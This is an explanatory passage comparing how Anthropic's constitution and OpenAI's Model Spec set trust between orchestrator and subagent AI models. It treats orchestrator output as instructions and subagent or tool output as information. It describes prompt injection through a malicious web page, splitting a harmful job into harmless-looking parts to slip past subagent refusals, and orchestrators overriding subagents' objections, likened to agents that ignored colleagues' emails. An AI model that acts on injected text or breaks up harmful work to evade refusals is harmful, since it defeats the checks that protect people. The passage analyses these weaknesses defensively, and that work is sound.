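The version of Claude's constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 treats an orchestrator as the operator or user of its subagents. An operator is normally a business that builds a product on the model, and a user is whoever talks to it. A subagent should therefore trust the orchestrator's instructions as much as it would trust an operator's or user's, but it can still refuse a seriously harmful order. The orchestrator should treat the subagent's output as information, not as instructions.

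OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's, then the user's. Instructions in a tool's output have no authority by default. This includes instructions in a subagent's reply when an orchestrator calls the subagent as a tool.

These rules make it harder for a subagent that has read a malicious web page to take control of the whole system. They offer less protection when the orchestrator has divided a harmful job into harmless-looking parts, because a subagent can refuse only what it recognises as harmful. A subagent's objection also has no more authority than the rest of its reply, so an orchestrator that misjudges the objection can carry on, much as agents in the consultancy ignored their colleagues' emails.
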